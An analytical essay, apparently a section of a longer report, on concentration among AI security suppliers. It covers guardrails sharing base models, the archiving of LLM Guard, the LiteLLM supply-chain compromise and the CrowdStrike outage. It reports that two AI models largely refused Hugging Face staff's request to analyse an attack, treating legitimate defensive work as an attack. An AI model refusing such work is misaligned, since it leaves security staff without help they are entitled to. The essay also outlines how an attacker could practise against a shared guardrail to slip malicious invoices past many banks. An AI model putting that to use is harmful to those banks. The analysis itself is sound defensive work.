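Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. Ten firms with 10% each score 10 × 10² = 1,000. If two pairs of them merge, two firms have 20% and six have 10%, and the score is 2 × 20² + 6 × 10² = 1,400. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000.

A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so each of those two mergers added 200 points. *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's US merger guidelines calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and an increase of more than 100 points significant. A merger that meets both conditions is presumed illegal, though the companies can rebut the presumption. The same presumption applies if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100.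 Neither merger in the example would be presumed illegal under either test. If the two merged firms then combined, the new firm would have 40% of the market and the index would rise to 2,200, so the merger would be presumed illegal under both.

Nobody can calculate the index for AI security from public figures. In August, Gartner published spending by segment but not vendors' shares. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B* (2026) counts nearly 60 vendors, but the report it announces lists vendor shares only for cloud security, where Wiz had the largest share in 2025.

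The number of vendors is a poor measure of market concentration. Sixty equal firms would score 167 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but if three of them had 30% each and the rest shared 10%, the score would be about 2,700. Market shares are also uncertain because analysts disagree about the size of the market. Gartner forecasts $16.4 billion for 2030 and Dell'Oro nearly $8 billion, so the same revenue would give a vendor about twice the share under Dell'Oro's forecast. When a platform vendor includes a guardrail in a suite at no extra charge, the guardrail may have many users and no recorded revenue.

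Even complete sales data would not show which products share components. Suppose ten guardrail brands each have 10% of the market, but six run on one base model and four on another. The concentration index, which is the sum of squared market shares, is 1,000 by brand and 60² + 40² = 5,200 by model. The brand figure matters more to someone worried about prices, while the model figure matters more to someone worried that one attack could get past many banks' guardrails.

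### Common models, tests and providers

The base models behind open guardrails are publicly known, and several guardrails share one. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner, two of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues compared, are both adaptations of Meta's Llama models. Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's open injection detector are both built on DeBERTa, a family of language models from Microsoft. A bank that ran Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector together would be using two companies' products built on the same model family. The two might still catch different attacks, because their makers trained them on different examples, but the bank would have to test whether they do.

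Commercial vendors seldom disclose which open models their products use, so it is unclear how many paid guardrails share the same ones. Palo Alto Networks has described how its runtime protection service works with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for deciding which checks run at each point in a conversation, though that doesn't mean the service is built on the toolkit. But if a bank used the toolkit to call two vendors' detectors and forgot to apply it to uploaded files, neither detector would receive those files.

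Vendors that use the same test collections can also develop the same blind spots, which are harder to notice. Suppose two vendors improve their guardrails until each blocks 99% of the same public collection, which contains no attacks written in Dutch. Both could then miss most Dutch attacks, and neither vendor would see this in its test results. Test data is commonly reused, and GuardBench consists mostly of older datasets.

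Security vendors also depend on a few AI developers, who can change what their models will do. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, its staff asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack. The models largely refused, apparently treating the request as an attempt to launch an attack. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. Fifteen security vendors have formed an alliance that proposes to make the models their products use interchangeable.

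Those vendors mostly use AI to investigate attacks, but a guardrail that uses a hosted model to judge suspicious text depends on its supplier in the same way. If the model refuses to discuss the text, the guardrail has no verdict, and its maker must have decided in advance whether to block the request or let it through. Several brands that rely on that model could have this problem on the same day. A substitute model would keep the guardrail running but with a different miss rate, so the vendor would have to test every substitute beforehand.

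### What happened to the open-source tools

LLM Guard, a guardrail toolkit with the same MIT licence as Promptfoo, shows how much the benefit of open-source code depends on maintenance. Its more than 35 scanners look for things like prompt injections and personal data. Laiyer AI created the toolkit in 2023, Protect AI acquired Laiyer AI in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI, including LLM Guard, in July 2025.

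Work on LLM Guard was uneven even before Palo Alto Networks bought its developer, Protect AI. About a year after the project began, RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* showed 492 commits, the latest three months old. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded new code on 13 May 2025, two weeks after Palo Alto Networks announced the purchase. The directory DEV.co gives 15 December 2025 as the last update. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben for Grepture, reports that the project became read-only on 9 July 2026. Grepture sells a gateway as a replacement.

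The sale may have caused maintenance to end sooner, since Palo Alto Networks had its own commercial product to sell, but the earlier three-month gap suggests that the project might have stalled anyway. The number of people who had bookmarked the project roughly doubled between May 2025 and DEV.co's listing, so interest was still growing as maintenance stopped.

The archived code still runs. However, its owner will no longer repair flaws in it, add patterns for new kinds of password or retrain its injection detector. Ben describes three ways out, each with a cost:

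- A bank can assemble replacements from other open-source libraries, and must then host, tune and update several tools.
- It can maintain a private copy, which needs staff who can repair the code and retrain the models indefinitely.
- It can move the checks to a gateway, which takes little programming but usually lacks the rarer scanners and creates a new dependence on the gateway's supplier.

Volunteers have listed a community copy on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, and promise to update it more often than the original. They may keep that promise for years or for only a few months, so a bank would want to know who they are.

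Three other widely used tools belong to large companies that did not get them by buying a security start-up. NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails and maintains garak, a scanner that probes language models for weaknesses, which the researcher Leon Derczynski started. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence. Microsoft's red team created PyRIT, a toolkit for automating attacks on AI systems, and released it under the MIT licence. None of the three can be compared before and after an acquisition, as LLM Guard can. Their owners can pay for maintenance more easily than a start-up can, but they can also lose interest in the tools.

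### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway that lets an application call many providers' models in the same format. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The malicious code searched the computers it ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

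The attackers who compromised LiteLLM probably got in through a security product. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran whenever they prepared a release. Someone had compromised Trivy earlier and apparently stolen the credentials needed to publish LiteLLM. The attackers did not have to change LiteLLM's source code, so anyone who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

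A gateway is a valuable target because it holds the keys to every model its owner uses. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that malicious versions of one gateway could also spread through a customer's servers and leave attackers a way back in. A bank that had installed one of these versions would have had to replace every password and key on the affected machines.

LiteLLM is also a component of other software, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands, so a company could have installed it without knowing. Integrity360 puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, which at an even rate is about 88,000 in 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably far smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many are set to install a specific older version.

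Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were protected because it installed only component versions specified in advance. LiteLLM paused releases while it investigated, and published a clean version from a rebuilt system on 30 March.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike put more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No attacker was involved, but the outage disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare worldwide (Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*).

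CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, and starts early so that it can stop malicious programs that load at the same time. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, not just the program that failed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February of that year, when the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of the new detection rules listed 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every early rule accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value for that item, so they couldn't reveal the error.

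On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position of a list. The program that checked new rules approved them because it was also designed for a list of 21 items. On customers' computers, the list had no 21st item, so the software read past its end into memory it was not allowed to read, and Windows crashed. Because Falcon loads early during startup, the computers crashed again when they were restarted.

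CrowdStrike released the rules to all customers at once instead of starting with a small group of computers, so the error reached customers everywhere before anyone could stop it. Getting about 99% of the Windows machines back online took until 29 July. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and were unaffected.

The company then corrected the count, made the software check the length of the list before reading from it, and introduced staged releases. Customers can now choose when and where they receive such rules. Falcon's Windows certification did not prevent the outage, because it covered each software release together with the rules that existed at the time, and the harmful rule came five months later.

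A guardrail vendor also sends new detection rules to all its customers quickly, and a customer of a hosted guardrail may not know that it has changed. But a hosted guardrail doesn't run in the kernel of the bank's computers. If an update breaks it, the vendor can restore the old version on its own servers without having to repair millions of machines. Products that run on employees' laptops are closer to the CrowdStrike case, especially if they can shut agents down, because a faulty rule could then stop agents that are working properly at many companies.

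If a hosted guardrail stops responding, the bank loses either the assistant or its protection, depending on whether the system blocks or allows unchecked requests. An update can also make the guardrail less accurate without taking it offline. If the false refusal rate rose from 1% to 30%, the bank would wrongly block 6,000 requests a day instead of 200. Complaints would reveal that within hours, but if the guardrail began missing more attacks, the bank might not notice for weeks.

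Adding a second guardrail can make outages more frequent. Suppose two guardrails are each unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, at independent times. If every request must pass both, the assistant is down for about 17.5 hours a year. If the second is used only when the first fails, and takes over immediately, the assistant is down for about half a minute a year. This improves availability for the bank, but only one guardrail checks each invoice.

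### The argument about uniform software

Concern about everyone using the same product long predates AI security. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because nearly all personal computers shared the same flaws. They cited an estimate that Windows accounted for 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. An infected computer could attack the next one without first identifying its software, so a single worm could spread through the whole network.

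The central distinction Geer and colleagues drew is between redundancy and diversity. A spare copy of a system protects against a random fault, such as a broken disk, but not against an attack that works on every copy. To protect against such an attack, the owner needs a different system. Geer and colleagues also argued that Microsoft tied its products tightly together to keep customers from leaving, and that the resulting complexity created more flaws. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government, and that Microsoft should publish the interfaces competitors needed.

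A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case published the report, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after it came out (CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006)).

Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, replied that the computers were less alike than Geer's group supposed. He questioned what counted as "essentially the same software" when software has so many versions and settings. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange with Geer, he also stressed cost, pointing out that airlines standardise their fleets to save money instead of buying many types of aircraft in case one has a design defect.

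Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, objected that an intelligent attacker, unlike a random fault, can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, and that the defender has to spend about twice as much to run both.

Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 co-authors, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and updates. He thought one system secured by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew each less well. He also doubted that two systems were enough, since South America's potatoes are resilient because they come in hundreds of varieties. By that reasoning, the 50% limit achieves little, because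 two systems with half the market each would comply with it and still score 5,000 on the index.

Buyers of AI security products can draw on the findings of a 2007 workshop held for the US Air Force. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider (2008) reports that whether uniform or diverse software is safer depends on the kind of attack. Uniformity helps against attacks on badly configured systems, because experts can prepare one good configuration for everyone, but it makes attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging. Diversity can make things worse where machines trust each other, since an attacker needs only one weak machine to reach the rest.

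The bank has an example of each kind. Sending uploaded files around the guardrail is a configuration error, and a platform that routes every file correctly by default would prevent it for all its customers. A doctored invoice that gets past one guardrail model will probably get past it at every bank that uses it, so sharing a model is a disadvantage in that case. An assistant that accepts whatever another agent sends it is only as safe as that agent, even if a different vendor protects each of them.

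In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider recommended uniform software combined with automatic variation. Windows Vista, for example, placed programs at random positions in memory, so an attack that relied on fixed positions usually crashed the program instead of taking control of it. Automatic variation probably works less well for guardrails. An instruction hidden in text doesn't depend on memory positions, and even if vendors gave each customer a slightly different model, models with a common origin tend to make the same mistakes.

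Popularity also attracts attackers. Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of using a common product the "monoculture penalty". An attacker can buy a popular guardrail, practise on it in private until a malicious invoice gets through, and then send that invoice to every bank known to use it. The same work would seldom be worthwhile for a guardrail with five customers. However, vendors with many customers have more reason and more money to fix flaws quickly. Geer himself later wrote in ACM Queue that there are advantages both to having all computers alike and to having them all different.

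### What large suppliers can do better

The strongest argument for concentration may be that many organisations have no specialist AI protection. Suppose a start-up's guardrail catches 80% of attacks and 10% of companies use it, while a platform's guardrail catches 60% but comes with a suite that half of companies own and have switched on. If all companies receive the same number of attacks, the start-up's guardrail stops 8% of the total and the platform's stops 30%, although a bank choosing between the two might reasonably prefer the start-up's.

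Large vendors can also afford more research. Palo Alto Networks' revenue in one recent quarter, including CyberArk's, was $3.41 billion, more than Gartner expects all customers combined to spend on securing AI in 2026. This revenue indicates the company's capacity to fund AI security research but doesn't measure how much it actually spends.

A vendor with thousands of customers can learn from an attack on one and send the others a rule against it the same day. A faulty update can spread through the same kind of channel, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. Testing each rule on a small group first reduces that risk but delays protection for everyone else, so customers have to decide how many hours of exposure to a new attack they will accept to avoid a bad update.

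### Measures and their costs

The bank can protect itself most cheaply by deciding in advance what the assistant does when a supplier fails. For example, the assistant could keep answering questions about balances but stop reading documents until the guardrail is working again. Building and testing this fallback mode takes some developer time, and customers lose part of the service during an outage.

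Waiting a day before installing new versions would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. The delay would also hold back legitimate updates, so the bank needs a way to install urgent fixes immediately. The bank can delay changes to a hosted guardrail only if the supplier offers that option.

Exit terms can require a supplier to give a year's notice before it discontinues a product, keep the product working during that time and hand over the bank's data in a usable form. A supplier will probably charge for these promises, and a small one may refuse to make them. They offer little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to have exit plans for the technology services that support their critical functions. An untested plan can still fail, and testing it means running the replacement product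 for a while.

The bank can make its policies portable by writing its rules in plain terms, with a test for each, and translating them into every product's settings. A rule such as "Never send an account number to an outside model" means the same under any supplier. The translation takes staff time, and the bank must either give up features that only one product has or maintain them separately. It should also copy its logs to storage it controls, in a common format. Storage is cheap at 20,000 requests a day, but the copy contains customers' messages and invoices, so the bank has one more sensitive database to protect.

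A contract can require vendors to disclose the base model, main test collections, software components and cloud region behind a product, and to report changes. Vendors would have to keep the list current, and some would consider it a trade secret. Publishing it would also help attackers, who could practise on the same model if it is open. Disclosing the list to customers in confidence avoids most of that problem.

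Each bank would still see only its own suppliers, but a financial regulator that collected every bank's list could discover that 40 banks using a dozen brands of guardrail all depend on one model. A register of these lists would cost money to maintain and would be an attractive target for attackers.

Competition authorities can ask merging companies for sales figures that aren't public. The Department of Justice can also count significant competitors when market shares are hard to measure. Reviewing more of these small deals would delay them, and investors might put less money into start-ups that were harder to sell, which could leave fewer independent suppliers. A limit like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would have a bigger drawback, since some customers would have to replace a product they had tested with one they hadn't.

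Their other proposal, common interfaces, would make it easier to replace one guardrail or gateway with another. Vendors would have to agree on the interfaces and then support them for years, even if a better design appeared. Shared standards are also shared components, as the Air Force workshop warned, and attackers will study them for weaknesses that affect every product using them.
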